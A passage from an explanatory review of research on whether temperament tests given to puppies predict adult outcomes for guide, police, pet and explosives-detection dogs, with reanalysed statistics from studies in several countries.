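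Schools also withdraw dogs for different reasons, and a test can only predict failure if it measures what a school fails dogs for. C-BARQ, a behaviour questionnaire filled in by people who live or work with the dog, had predicted success at other schools. But according to Hilby and colleagues, Guiding Eyes found it inadequate because the questions that predicted success did not match its main reasons for releasing dogs. A British puppy that ignores people after seeing the squirrel might grow into a dog that one school rejects for distraction and another keeps. The Californian study also counted breeding dogs as successes, but this probably made little difference, since Guide Dogs selected only about 5% of Harvey and colleagues' cohort for breeding.

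The two schools may have scored the puppies differently. In *Genetic influences on puppy and juvenile guide dog behaviour*, Hunt (2025) gave a different set of six tasks to 399 British puppies at around eight weeks and found differences between assessors within one school. Scoring could well have differed more between the two schools using the PPA, because staff in another country learned it from written descriptions. According to the IWDBA slides, the handler's technique and the type of equipment also affect results.

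The two findings can be explained without any of these differences. Choosing the cut-off afterwards may have somewhat inflated the original result, and the later study was smaller, with about eight very low scorers. Together, these would produce much the same pattern even if the schools were identical. On that reading, the PPA can identify a few puppies with very poor prospects but is almost no help in predicting how the rest will do. The IWDBA slides, drawing on 35 years of puppy testing, similarly conclude that failure in extreme puppies can be predicted more accurately than other outcomes, but they give no figures for this.

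Blythe (2020), in *Factors influencing training success in guide dogs*, reports that Guide Dogs now uses an assessment of six-to-eight-week-old puppies to select them and match them with volunteers, and that five stimuli in the assessment were linked to qualification and withdrawal. Blythe, who also worked on the 2013 study, calls the assessment novel, though it could be a version of the PPA. Either way, three subtests, then one, then five were predictive at Guide Dogs, and none were in California. There would be more reason to trust the subtests if the same few had kept predicting success.

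Researchers also still cite the 2013 study in support of early testing. *Prediction of assistance dog training outcomes using machine learning* (Amirhosseini, Serpell and colleagues, 2025) lists it among studies showing that behaviour may provide useful indicators of training potential as early as eight weeks, but omits the Californian trial. This description of the 2013 study is fair for the 15 lowest scorers, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the test can tell promising puppies from ordinary ones.

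A proper check of the cut-off would need far more low scorers. Guide Dogs would have to test about a year's worth of puppies to find 45, then raise and train them all without telling the trainers the dogs' scores.

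## Puppy tests for police and military dogs

Police dog breeders want puppies that will chase, grab and hold on, while guide-dog schools mostly want calm ones. Researchers in Sweden, South Africa and the Czech Republic tested German shepherd puppies at seven or eight weeks and later found out how the dogs turned out. The Swedish test predicted almost nothing, and the Czech test had modest predictive value. The South African team reported that its test predicted outcomes well enough to select police dogs at eight weeks.

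### Sweden: 630 puppies tested again as adults

*The use of a behaviour test for the selection of dogs* (Wilsson and Sundgren, 1997) reports results from a test that the Swedish Dog Training Centre had already used on young adults. The sample was 1,310 German shepherds and 797 Labradors aged 450 to 600 days. One experienced person took every dog through seven situations and scored ten characteristics, including prey drive (the urge to chase and seize) and sharpness (a tendency to react with aggression). Dogs in different kinds of service had different profiles, but they resembled one another more than they resembled dogs found unsuitable. The adult test therefore seems to measure something relevant to the work, unless the Centre had used the test to help decide which dogs were suitable.

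Wilsson and Sundgren then asked whether a test at eight weeks could give the same information a year earlier. *Behaviour test for eight-week old puppies* (1998) compares the puppy scores of 630 German shepherds with their results at 450 to 600 days. According to Brady and colleagues, the testers rated how willingly a puppy greeted a stranger, whether it investigated a toy or began playing at once, and whether it brought back a ball. Their other measures included how soon a puppy yelped and how many objects it visited in an arena, according to *Increased resistance to sudden noise by audio stimulation during early ontogeny* (Chaloupková, Svobodová and colleagues, 2018).

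The Institute of Canine Biology quotes their conclusion that the match between puppy scores and adult performance was "negligible", making the test useless for predicting suitability for service. Riemer and colleagues also report that the scores corresponded poorly with adult behaviour and performance as service dogs. Brady and colleagues found one exception, a link between friendliness towards people in puppyhood and cooperation in adulthood.

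A study of 630 dogs has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.11, at which the puppy score would account for little more than 1% of the variation among adults. Wilsson and Sundgren were therefore very unlikely to miss a link strong enough to help a breeder. Some of the puppy scores were modestly heritable, so a kennel could have bred puppies that scored higher on the test without producing better adults, as reportedly happened at San Rafael.

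The Swedish Armed Forces now choose their dogs much later. Their breeding programme, which began in 2005, produces 200 to 300 German shepherds a year and gives each a 12-part test at about 16 months, according to the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences' project page *Does the Swedish Armed Forces' temperament test give information on genetic differences*. By then the volunteers who raised the dogs can also rate them, and many of their ratings agree with the army's test, according to Faunalytics' *Dogs First Years Predict The Outcome Of Future Behaviors*.

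### South Africa: eight tests from eight weeks to nine months

Up to 70% of the dogs bred by the South African Police Service were unsuitable for police work. Slabbert and Odendaal followed 167 German shepherds from 49 litters, born between January 1994 and March 1996, through eight tests. Four handlers with at least ten years' experience scored all eight tests, seven of them on a ten-point scale.

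At eight weeks, each puppy had to go through a tunnel, up and down some steps and over an A-frame to reach its handler. In the retrieving test, at eight and 12 weeks, the handler threw a favourite toy. The puppy could earn two points each for paying attention, approaching the toy, finding it, picking it up and carrying it straight back. In the startle test, at 12 and 16 weeks, a stranger jumped out from behind a bush or wall. A puppy that fled and did not return scored 0, one that fled and came back scored 5, and one that barked or attacked scored 10. In the aggression test, at six and nine months, a stranger struck at the dog with an old rag. A dog that hid behind the handler scored 0, one that stood firm scored 5, and one that bit the rag and held on scored 10.

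To qualify, a dog had to pass a 103-day patrol course with an average mark of 80%, which the police could judge only when it was 18 to 24 months old. Of the 167 dogs, 71 (43%) qualified. Slabbert and Odendaal treat scores of 0 to 4 as low. From their counts, we can calculate how well each test would have predicted the results if the police had assumed that every low scorer would fail and every other dog would qualify.

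| Test | Age | Low scorers that failed | Other dogs that qualified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 8 weeks | 53 of 77 (69%) | 47 of 90 (52%) | 60% |
| Retrieving | 8 weeks | 79 of 102 (77%) | 48 of 65 (74%) | 76% |
| Retrieving | 12 weeks | 66 of 85 (78%) | 52 of 82 (63%) | 71% |
| Startle | 12 weeks | 36 of 50 (72%) | 57 of 117 (49%) | 56% |
| Startle | 16 weeks | 32 of 44 (73%) | 59 of 123 (48%) | 54% |
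| Aggression | 6 months | 75 of 97 (77%) | 49 of 70 (70%) | 74% |
| Aggression | 9 months | 79 of 90 (88%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 83% |

Predicting failure for every dog would have been 57% accurate. Both startle tests were slightly less accurate, even though successful dogs had significantly higher startle scores on average. The remaining test, three blank shots at 12 weeks, could not separate the puppies because 158 of the 167 passed. Staff had been firing blanks near them since they were six weeks old.

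Retrieving scores at eight weeks predicted adult outcomes far better than any score from the guide-dog schools. If the police had kept only puppies that scored 5 or more, they would have had to breed about 247 puppies instead of 167 to get the same 71 police dogs, but they would have raised only about 96 of them past eight weeks. This would save a lot of money wherever rearing and training cost much more than breeding.

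Slabbert and Odendaal also combined retrieving at eight weeks with both aggression tests, and reported that the combination correctly predicted 81.7% of unsuccessful dogs and 91.7% of successful ones. Those percentages match whole numbers of dogs only if the labels are swapped, meaning that 58 of the 71 successful dogs (81.7%) and 88 of the 96 unsuccessful ones (91.7%) were predicted correctly. Overall accuracy would then be 87%. The aggression test at nine months alone reaches 83%, so the two earlier tests add only about seven correct predictions among 167 dogs.

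Dogs are also no longer puppies at nine months, and by then these dogs had practised for up to three months biting a rag that a mock assailant swung at them, so the test partly measured their progress in police training. Slabbert and Odendaal acknowledge that testing at nine months saves little time, since the police had previously decided at 12 to 18 months. The case for testing puppies therefore depends on the retrieving score at eight weeks.

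### The Czech Republic: play, noise and body weight

The Czech police breed German shepherds at their own kennels and give each puppy ten short tasks at seven weeks. One person scores each task from 0 to 5. Svobodová, Vápeník and colleagues analysed 206 puppies in *Testing German shepherd puppies to assess their chances of certification* (2008). Of these, 148 (72%) later passed certification and 58 failed. Scores on many tasks rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, which groups related scores, to reduce the ten tasks to three factors. They then entered the three factors and each puppy's weight on the test day into a statistical model.

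The last column below shows effect sizes, roughly converted from their test statistics. Each is the change in the odds of passing for a puppy one standard deviation further in the favourable direction on a predictor, with the other predictors held equal.

| Predictor | What went into it | Puppies more likely to pass | P value | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | Weight when tested | Heavier | 0.0005 | 1.7 |
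| Play | Fetching a tennis ball, tug of war | Keener | 0.0007 | 1.7 |
| Noise | Three tasks with sudden or loud sounds | Less reactive | 0.023 | 1.4 |
| Movement | Obstacles, new places, meeting the tester | Less active | 0.022 | 1.4 |

An otherwise average puppy that scored one standard deviation above the mean on play would have about an 81% chance of certification, compared with about 60% for one that scored one standard deviation below. The difference is real but a weak basis for rejecting puppies. If the police had rejected the fifth of the puppies that played least, roughly 55% of those rejected would have passed. Svobodová and colleagues call the test "a reliable tool" for predicting service ability, which is too strong for effects of this size.

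Puppies' weight predicted certification as well as the best group of tasks did. Heavier puppies may come from smaller litters or healthier mothers, and males usually weigh more than females, so weight could be a proxy for any of these factors. Riemer and colleagues cite a study of 15-month-old German shepherds in which growth rate, litter size and similar factors were related to confidence and to how the dogs played with a tennis ball, so early growth could have a lasting connection with behaviour.

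The result for movement is harder to explain. The tester gives higher scores for responses the police consider better, but puppies with lower scores on this factor, which covers half the tasks, were more likely to pass. A kennel that added up all ten scores would have rewarded behaviour associated with a slightly lower chance of passing. In South Africa, by contrast, puppies that managed the obstacles well were more likely to succeed.

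Svobodová and colleagues describe the promising puppies as those that reacted weakly to noise. Brady and colleagues report this result the wrong way round, writing that puppies less afraid of noise were less likely to pass.

Later work at the Czech kennels casts some doubt on what the scores mean. Chaloupková and colleagues played ordinary radio programmes to 19 puppies for 20 minutes three times a day, from 16 to 32 days of age. At seven weeks, these puppies coped better with the sudden noise of a shovel, one of the tasks in the noise factor, than 18 puppies from the same mothers that had heard no radio. If kennels can raise a score this easily, the same score may mean different things in puppies from different kennels. In *Cortisol and Secretory Immunoglobulin A Response to Stress in German Shepherd Dogs* (Svobodová, Chaloupková and colleagues, 2014), the researchers left the puppy test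 out of their analysis because all the puppies in that group had the same score on eight of the ten tasks, so those tasks could not be used to rank them.

### Why the three countries got different answers

Riemer and colleagues suggest that puppy tests may predict outcomes, such as passing a course, better than they predict single traits. A dog passes or fails after months of work in many situations, so one bad day matters less than it would in a single adult test. The standard formula for the effect of such noise is

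observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of puppy score × reliability of adult measure)

where reliability is the share of the differences between dogs that would show up again if someone repeated the measurement. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 and the puppy score has a reliability of 0.7. If the adult measure is one reaction with a reliability of 0.3, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.27. If it is a pass or fail with a reliability of 0.9, they will observe about 0.48. Studies of outcomes could therefore look much more successful than studies of traits even if the puppies were equally predictable.

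But a correlation of 0.27 would have been easy to detect in a sample of 630 Swedish dogs. The Swedish scores also did not predict the dogs' actual performance in service, so noise in the adult measure can explain only a small part of the disagreement.

The two studies with favourable results were much smaller, and small samples are more likely to give extreme results by chance. In the Czech data, the correlation between play and certification was only about 0.24, and with 206 puppies the true figure could plausibly be from 0.1 to 0.4. In South Africa, the correlation between qualifying and scoring at least 5 for retrieving at eight weeks was about 0.5. Its plausible range is about 0.4 to 0.6, or a little wider because littermates tend to be alike, so chance alone cannot explain the difference from the Swedish result.

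Both teams also chose their predictors after they knew which dogs had succeeded, and measured accuracy on the same dogs. This could have affected the Czech model a lot, because its weaker predictors might easily fail to predict success in a new group of puppies. It matters less for the South African retrieving score, because seven of the eight tests gave significant results and the team didn't have to search for one that did. It probably inflated the 87% for the three combined tests, though.

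The most worrying weakness in the South African study is that the scorers knew the dogs. The same four handlers scored every test from eight weeks to nine months. The researcher kept the score sheets until each dog had passed or failed, but the handlers could still remember which puppies had looked promising. A rule against scoring one's own dog suggests that some of them were also raising dogs in the study, and Slabbert and Odendaal do not say whether the four helped choose dogs for the patrol course. If handlers gave keen retrievers more attention or the benefit of the doubt, this would have helped those dogs pass and made the puppy tests look more predictive than they were. Any such influence in the Swedish study would have made the puppy and adult results agree more closely, so it cannot explain why they barely agreed.

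The Czech police had probably been selecting puppies with the test for years by 2008, since the researchers wrote in 2014 that it had been in routine use for more than 20 years. This could have biased the study in either direction. Trainers who knew a puppy's score might have treated it differently, which could make the test look more predictive than it was. But if the police had already removed the worst puppies, the 206 that remained would have been more alike, and the test would look less predictive than it was.

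The South African dogs also stayed with the police from birth, and the patrol course examined some of the same skills as the puppy tests. Dogs had to fetch an object thrown at least 15 metres and find four small items in long grass. Inability to retrieve was the second most common reason for failure, after lack of aggression. A puppy that already liked fetching therefore had an advantage in part of the final exam. Wilsson and Sundgren were looking for dogs for several kinds of service, where fetching may have mattered less.

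### How much to trust fetching and chasing

Both favourable studies found that puppies keen to fetch were more likely to become police dogs, and the play factor in the Czech study also included tug of war. But the less favourable Swedish study also tested reactions to a toy and returning a ball, and it involved more dogs than the other two studies together. Brady and colleagues found that play with objects predicted success among police dogs, detection dogs and dogs in working trials, but not reliably among guide dogs.

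Another Swedish project provides weak support. In the conference slides *An evaluation of an 8-week puppy test*, Forkman, Fält and colleagues describe giving 740 puppies a test with 11 situations. They compared the puppy scores of 197 dogs, from many breeds, with results from a national behaviour test at about 18 months. The only significant link of the kind they had hoped for was between chasing or biting a small ball as a puppy and readiness to chase as an adult. Puppy play did not significantly predict how keenly the adults played tug of war. Comparing four puppy factors and four overall ratings with five adult traits gives 40 pairs, about two of which would look significant by chance. Forkman and colleagues called the results work in progress and advised treating them with caution.

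Slabbert and Odendaal cite earlier Swedish evidence that fetching at eight weeks is partly inherited in army German shepherds. *Selecting Dogs for Explosives Detection*, a 2020 review, argues that puppy behaviours which predict adult ones probably have a strong genetic basis, because they persist through changes of environment. This makes fetching a reasonable candidate predictor, but a trait can be partly inherited at eight weeks and still be nearly useless for forecasting, as the Swedish puppy scores show.

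Teaching puppies to retrieve may also make the retrieving test less predictive. Pfaffenberger found that almost any puppy could learn to retrieve, but those that needed teaching did not become willing workers. The South African staff encouraged their puppies to fetch at least twice a week after the first test, and by 12 weeks the retrieving score was a slightly worse predictor, down from 76% to 71%. Chance could explain the drop, but a breeder who uses fetching as a test would do well to score it before anyone practises it with the puppies.

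*Dog Breeds for the Future*, a 2026 review, still calls an early, simple and highly predictive puppy test a "Holy Grail" that nobody has published. A police breeder deciding between two similar littermates has some reason to choose the one that retrieves a ball. Rejecting a puppy because it ignores the ball is harder to justify, since even in South Africa 23 of the 102 puppies with low retrieving scores at eight weeks became police dogs.

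## Border collies tested at birth, at six weeks and as adults

Whether a dog qualifies depends on its health, its trainers and the school's standards as well as its behaviour. A puppy test could therefore fail to predict which dogs qualify even if their characters hardly changed as they grew up. To find out whether their characters do change, researchers have to test the same dogs at different ages and compare the scores. Riemer and colleagues did this in Vienna with Border collies that became pets. They tested 99 puppies from 18 litters at 2 to 10 days old, 134 puppies at 40 to 50 days (including 93 of the first group) and 50 adults at 1.5 to 2 years.

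The researchers were studying trait stability, which is how closely dogs keep their rank order on a behaviour from one age to another. Dogs can change a lot and still have high trait stability. If every dog in a group becomes more fearful by the same amount, the most fearful puppy is still the most fearful adult.

### The three tests

The newborn test came from a German dog trainer, Erik Kersting. Some trainers use such tests to help choose working dogs, but nobody had checked whether they predict anything. The experimenter put each puppy alone on a blanket marked into 16 squares and, for two minutes, recorded how much it moved and how long and loudly it cried. The experimenter then put a finger in the puppy's mouth and scored how hard it sucked, from 0 for refusing the finger to 12 for sucking hard enough to hold up its own weight.

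Riemer and colleagues expected active newborns to become bold dogs that explored a lot, partly because active human newborns tend to become active children. They expected newborns that cried a lot to struggle when held and to bark or growl at a threatening stranger. Trainers also believed that puppies that sucked strongly became playful dogs.

The puppy test took about 20 minutes, usually in an unfamiliar room at the breeder's home. Owners brought the adult dogs to the team's laboratory. The team designed the adult test mainly for other research, so they used only the five parts that best matched the puppy test. The correlations below are rough conversions from the published test statistics, and a positive figure means the link was in the expected direction.

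| Behaviour | At 40 to 50 days | At 1.5 to 2 years | Correlation | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Puppy is free to explore a room | Dog is free to explore a room while its owner ignores it | 0.39 | 0.008 |
| Greeting | Stranger crouches and calls | Stranger walks in and pets the dog | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Play | Stranger throws a soft toy | Owner throws a tennis ball | −0.14 | 0.37 |
| Boldness | Toy like a paper bag moves erratically | Toy dog rolls along making a laughing noise | 0.10 | 0.50 |
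| Response to pressure (six comparisons) | Stranger turns the puppy on its back, examines it and stares at it | Stranger approaches slowly, staring | −0.19 to 0.25 | 0.11 or higher |

### What the early tests predicted

The newborn test did not predict later behaviour. Of the 11 links that Riemer and colleagues looked for, only one had a p value below 0.05, and it was in the opposite direction to the one expected. Newborns that cried more and sucked more weakly struggled less at six weeks (p = 0.013). This link was no longer significant after the usual correction for testing many links, which lowers the p value required. Crying and sucking also varied with a newborn's weight and how long it had been away from its mother, so a trainer who did not account for these two factors would partly be scoring them.

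Only exploration showed a significant link between six weeks and adulthood. Puppies that moved around and sniffed more in a new room tended to do the same as adults. Riemer and colleagues report that this result survived correction for multiple comparisons, which is true if the correction covers only the four directly matched behaviours. Correcting for all ten puppy-to-adult comparisons would require the smallest p value to be below 0.005 (0.05/10). Goddard and Beilharz had found that a puppy's activity was a poor guide to its activity as an adult, so the finding needs to be replicated in other dogs.

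The study found no link for greeting, play or boldness, but only 45 dogs took both tests. If the true correlation for a behaviour were 0.30, a study of this size would detect it only about half the time. The results do make strong links unlikely, and the true correlation for greeting is probably below 0.3. Riemer and colleagues argue that links too weak to detect in their sample would be of little use in assessing a single puppy.

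Poor scoring is an unlikely explanation, because when a second person scored some of the videos, kappa was between 0.67 and 1.0 for the rated items in the puppy test. But the puppies were younger than about nine or ten weeks, when fear typically rises, so the boldness test may have been less informative. Pets also lead more varied lives than working dogs, so their behaviour may diverge more as they grow up.

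Litter had a significant effect on all seven puppy scores, but no effect on the adult scores remained significant after correction. Some of a puppy's behaviour at six weeks therefore seems to come from the genes, mother and early home it shares with its littermates, and this influence appears to fade with age. Riemer and colleagues compare this with a study of adoptive siblings, whose IQs correlated at 0.26 at age eight and at almost zero ten years later.

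The litter effect may have faded less than it appears to have. A modest effect would have been hard to detect with only 50 adults. The team also tested each litter at its own breeder's home, so differences between rooms could have made the litters look more different than they were. They tested all the adults in the laboratory, with the same setup.

### Changing dogs or inconsistent tests

A low correlation between two ages can mean that the dogs changed, or that the two tests measured different things. Later work from Vienna suggests that the adult tests measure something lasting. In *Individual and group level personality change across the lifespan in dogs* (2020), Turcsán, Wallis and colleagues gave 37 Border collies the same hour-long test twice, on average 3.8 years apart. The test's 15 parts include close versions of all five adult situations in the table. The dogs were between six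 months and seven years old at the first test, and all five traits the test measures were consistent over the interval.

Puppies' scores are at least partly repeatable. *Does Subjective Rating Reflect Behavioural Coding?*, a study of two-month-old puppies, retested some of them and found good consistency on the main trait. But Riemer and colleagues cite another study that tested 30 puppies at seven weeks and again at 16 weeks, and found no relation between their social behaviour at the two ages. Together these results suggest that many puppies really change, although using different tests for puppies and adults must also lower the correlations.

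Border collies may already be fairly consistent by six months. In *Individual and group level trajectories of behavioural development in Border collies* (Riemer, Müller and colleagues, 2016), owners rated 69 dogs at 6, 12 and 18 to 24 months, and all five personality scores were highly correlated across the three ages. Some of that consistency could be due to owners, who may have kept the same opinion of a dog while it changed. A Finnish study avoided this problem by testing 99 puppies directly, at three to seven months and again as adults, according to BBC Science Focus' *These (very cute) puppy tests could reveal your dog's personality*. Science News' *How science can help you train your puppy* reports that many traits lasted, especially in puppies first tested at six or seven months.

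### Eight breeds and a Dutch assistance-dog programme

Robinson, Thompson and Ha (2016), in *Puppy Temperament Assessments Predict Breed and American Kennel Club Group*, followed dogs for much longer, testing 52 puppies from eight breeds at seven weeks and assessing 34 dogs at six years. The puppy scores predicted two of eight adult measures, and the researchers judged those scores unreliable overall. Mixing breeds should have made prediction easier, because lasting differences between breeds would have raised the correlation between puppy and adult scores. The puppies did differ by breed, and three of the puppy measures were enough to predict a puppy's breed.

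*Temperament as a Window to Dogs' Past and Future* (Ferrans, 2025) is more favourable to early testing. Ferrans assessed puppies repeatedly from eight to 20 weeks and compared the results with their adult behaviour. Emotional reactivity stayed fairly stable, while experience and socialisation shaped other traits. The tests continued well past the usual age for a puppy test, so the study does not clearly support a single test at eight weeks.

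The Dutch organisation Hulphond Nederland assesses its future assistance dogs at about six months and again at about 13 months. Pijnenburg (2025), in *Assistance dog candidate selection based on temperament*, studied how these dogs reacted to being startled. At both ages, someone dropped a metal box of marbles a few metres from the dog. At 13 months, the dogs also saw an umbrella open suddenly and a remote-controlled car drive back and forth.

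Only 13 dogs took the assessment at both six and 13 months. Pijnenburg scored five patterns of reaction, such as fearful avoidance. Correlations between individual dogs' scores at the two ages ranged from −0.05 to 0.31, and none was significant. With 13 dogs, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a useful one. The data are therefore too limited to support Pijnenburg's conclusion that reactions at six months cannot predict reactions at 13 months.

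Even the dogs' reactions at 13 months had little connection with whether the organisation accepted them for training. Of 34 dogs, it accepted 27 and rejected seven for their behaviour. The two groups differed on only one of the five patterns. Rejected dogs were more likely to keep away from both the object and the handler.

### Odds for a single puppy

*Personality Consistency in Dogs* (Fratkin, Sinn and colleagues, 2013) combined 31 studies that had measured the same dogs more than once. The average correlation between the two measurements was 0.30 for dogs first tested before 12 months of age and 0.51 for older dogs.

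A correlation is hard to apply to a single dog, but it is easy to convert into odds. Suppose scores at both ages follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. The chance that a puppy in the top half on some trait will still be in the top half as an adult is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The formula comes from treating the adult score as a mixture of the puppy score and an independent random part:

adult score = *r* × puppy score + √(1 − *r*²) × random part

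When each dog is plotted with its puppy score on one axis and the random part on the other, the dogs form a round cloud. The share of dogs in any wedge drawn from the centre therefore depends only on the wedge's angle. Dogs above average at both ages fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(*r*), so their share of all dogs is that angle divided by 2π. P is this share divided by one half, the share of dogs that were above average as puppies.

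With *r* = 0.30, arcsin(*r*) is about 0.305, so P is 0.5 + 0.305/3.142, or 60%. The last column below applies the same assumptions to extreme-scoring puppies, which matter more to a school.

| Correlation | Top-half puppies still in the top half as adults | Most fearful tenth of puppies still in the most fearful tenth as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | 50% | 10% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 22% |
| 0.40 | 63% | 27% |
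| 0.51 | 67% | 33% |

At a correlation of 0.30, four in ten puppies picked from the bolder half of a group will be in the less bold half as adults, compared with five in ten picked at random. Among 100 puppies, only about two of the ten most fearful would be among the ten most fearful adults.

### What the averages hide

Fratkin and colleagues counted any dog under 12 months as a puppy, so the figure of 0.30 is not specific to puppy tests. Among the studies behind it, the average correlation was 0.14 in Scott and Bielfelt's analysis of the San Rafael tests and 0.53 in a study of guide dogs first assessed at about six months. But it was 0.83 in a study of 144 puppies first tested at about seven weeks, so age is clearly not the only reason for the spread.

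Five of the studies tested dogs as puppies and again as adults, and their average was higher, at 0.40. Fratkin and colleagues therefore object to the blanket claim that puppy tests don't work. Their objection is fair because 0.40 is well above chance, but with so few studies the true average could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.60.

The advantage of testing older dogs also depends on how far ahead a school wants to predict. When the two tests were less than ten weeks apart, the average correlation for dogs over a year old was 0.60. When they were more than 24 weeks apart, it fell to 0.32, compared with 0.39 for dogs first tested under a year old. The 0.32 comes from only four studies, and Turcsán's Border collies stayed consistent for much longer. Still, a school should not assume that a young adult's test results will correlate at 0.51 with its behaviour a year later.

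Using the same test twice gave an average of 0.49, while using different tests gave 0.27. The first Vienna study was therefore at a disadvantage, because its puppy and adult tests differed. Some of the gap may come from the setting, since researchers who change the test often change the place too, for example by testing a dog in a shelter and then sending a questionnaire to its new home.

Stability in young dogs also varied between traits.

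| Trait | First tested under 12 months | First tested over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Sociability | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Activity | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Fearfulness | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Responsiveness to training | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The figure for aggression in young dogs, which may encourage police breeders, rests on only two studies. Judging by Fratkin and colleagues' list of studies, these covered the South African police dogs and a group of guide dogs, both about six months old when researchers first measured their aggression. The figure therefore does not support testing for aggression at eight weeks. The figure for sociability in young dogs is so uncertain that the true value could be zero.

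Fearfulness was the most common reason for rejecting guide dogs in Australia, and it was one of the least stable traits in young dogs. At a correlation of 0.24 between tests, a puppy in the more fearful half has about a 58% chance of being in that half again when retested.

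## Detection dogs tested four times in their first year

Unlike the Border collies in Vienna, which grew up in many different homes, the explosives-detection dogs bred at Auburn University in Alabama are all raised in much the same way. Trainers assess each dog at about three months, at five or six months, at ten or eleven months and at the end of training. The early rounds are juvenile assessments, which are tests given between about three months of age and the start of formal training. Even with this uniform upbringing, the three-month scores were little help in predicting which dogs would succeed. The scores at a year were much more useful.

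### How Auburn raises and tests its dogs

*Investigation of the Behavioral Characteristics of Dogs Purpose-Bred* (Lazarowski, Haney and colleagues, 2018) describes the programme, which uses Labradors and crosses between Labradors and German wirehaired pointers. Puppies live with their mother and litter until seven weeks, then in Auburn's kennels, where staff get them used to new people and places. From six to ten months they live in prisons, where inmates enrolled in a 1,150-hour course look after and train them. They then return to Auburn for final training. Outside buyers test the trained dogs themselves and have 30 days to return one. A dog counts as a success if a buyer keeps it or Auburn keeps it for breeding.

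Lazarowski and colleagues described the newer version of the assessment in 2021. It starts with searching and play. The evaluator tosses a toy about a metre away while the handler holds the dog back for at least ten seconds. The evaluator then shuts the toy in a clear box and watches how long the dog keeps trying to get it. Next, the dog searches a warehouse for three hidden toys. In the final round, the dog searches for smokeless powder, an explosive, rather than toys.

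For the startle test, the dog walks a circuit where it meets an animal-like statue, a person or object that suddenly appears, a remote-controlled object that starts up as the dog approaches, and a loud noise. The handler then takes it on a leash through the campus or city centre, past traffic and strangers and over grates and open-backed stairs. Trainers score both parts with definitions adapted from the Behavior Checklist that guide-dog schools use. The evaluator also gives the dog an overall rating for detection work, from 1 (poorly suited) to 5 (good enough to breed from). Staff change the places and objects from one age to the next so that the dogs don't get used to them.

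### Sixty dogs from eight litters

The 2021 study followed all 60 dogs born in the colony between December 2018 and October 2019. Buyers took 23 and Auburn kept five for breeding, and these 28 (47%) counted as successes. The table gives the p values for links between test scores and success.

| Part of the assessment | 3 months | 5 months | 11 months | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startling stimuli | 0.011 | 0.06 overall, 0.036 for the statue | 0.001 | 0.001 |
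| Walk through a busy place | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.019 and 0.009 (two scores) | 0.01 |
| Searching and play | 0.048 for high arousal, nothing else | None significant | None significant | 0.005 for persistence, 0.019 for ignoring the handler |
| Overall rating | 0.72 | 0.028 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |

At three months, puppies that stayed calm or recovered quickly were more likely to succeed. By a rough conversion from the test statistics, a puppy one standard deviation calmer than average on the walk had about a 65% chance of success, compared with just under 30% for a puppy one standard deviation more fearful than average. Neither work drive, which combined searching with interest in the toy, nor the overall rating predicted success at that age.

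Lazarowski and colleagues tried 11 predictors at three months. If none were linked to success, there would be about a 43% chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05, so the result for arousal is weak. It also went in the opposite direction from the scoring, since trainers gave highly aroused puppies low marks. The results for startling stimuli and the walk are harder to dismiss. Neither meets the p < 0.0045 threshold of a strict correction, but two results that strong among 11 unrelated predictors would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The dogs came from only eight litters, though, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

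Work drive probably failed as a predictor because nearly all the dogs had enough of it. Of the 32 rejected dogs, 26 stayed at Auburn and did detection work in the laboratory. Most could search well enough but were too anxious to do it in a crowd. Work drive might predict success in a kennel whose dogs varied more in their keenness to search.

A researcher who didn't know the dogs scored a fifth of the assessments from video. Converted to rank correlations, the researcher's agreement with the trainer was 0.75 to 0.91 on startling stimuli and 0.39 to 0.67 on searching and play. They showed no significant agreement on the overall rating until the final round. Two senior trainers who watched the same puppies did agree on it, so they may have shared an idea of a promising puppy that outsiders couldn't see, but at three months that idea did not predict success.

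An earlier group from the same colony had different early predictors, mostly related to work rather than fear. In 2018, Lazarowski and colleagues compared 146 dogs, most of which buyers took for Vapor Wake, a demanding job in which the dog sniffs the air behind moving people for explosives. At three months, the dogs taken for Vapor Wake already scored higher than dogs that failed on focus, work effort and confidence on strange surfaces. The trainers had left out the startle tests at three and six months because they worried about making puppies permanently fearful, so the study can't confirm the later finding about startling stimuli.

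### From worse than guessing to 77%

*Behavioral components define operational suitability metric for detection dog success* (Zheng, Lazarowski and colleagues, 2026) covers 304 dogs from 48 litters. They appear to be different dogs from the 60 in the 2021 study, and nearly all of them took the older version of the assessment. Of these dogs, 190 (62.5%) were "operationally capable", meaning that a buyer kept them or Auburn bred from them. The other 114 included 24 that failed for medical reasons.

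One to three trainers scored each dog from 1 to 5 on seven aspects of work, such as hunting and focus, and on several aspects of environmental soundness. They then rated its overall suitability. Zheng and colleagues used 11 of the behaviour scores, leaving out the two startle scores because too many dogs lacked them. They trained a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, to predict the outcome, and tested it repeatedly on the 20% of dogs whose data they had held back.

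This analysis used the 180 dogs with complete scores at all four ages, so differences in which dogs were included can't explain the change in accuracy with age. The published results for one method are consistent with 115 of these dogs being capable and 65 failing, in which case guessing "capable" every time would have been correct for 64% of them.

| Information used | 3 months | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months |
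|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: always guess "capable" | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Behaviour scores and trainer's rating | 59% | 63% | 69% | 77% |
| Trainer's rating alone | 63% | 65% | 70% | 74% |
| All of the above plus litter, parents' ages, sex and other details | 66% | 67% | 71% | 75% |
| Formula that imitates the trainer's rating | 53% | 59% | 58% | 62% |

At three months, predictions from the behaviour scores and rating together were five percentage points less accurate than guessing. This can happen when a model fits chance patterns in one group of dogs that don't hold in others. With 180 dogs, each accuracy figure could easily be off by six or seven points, so the scores may have had slight predictive value at three and six months, but these results show no sign of it. The 69% accuracy at ten months suggests an improvement over guessing but doesn't establish one. The 77% at 12 months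 is clearly better than guessing and would mean about a third fewer errors.

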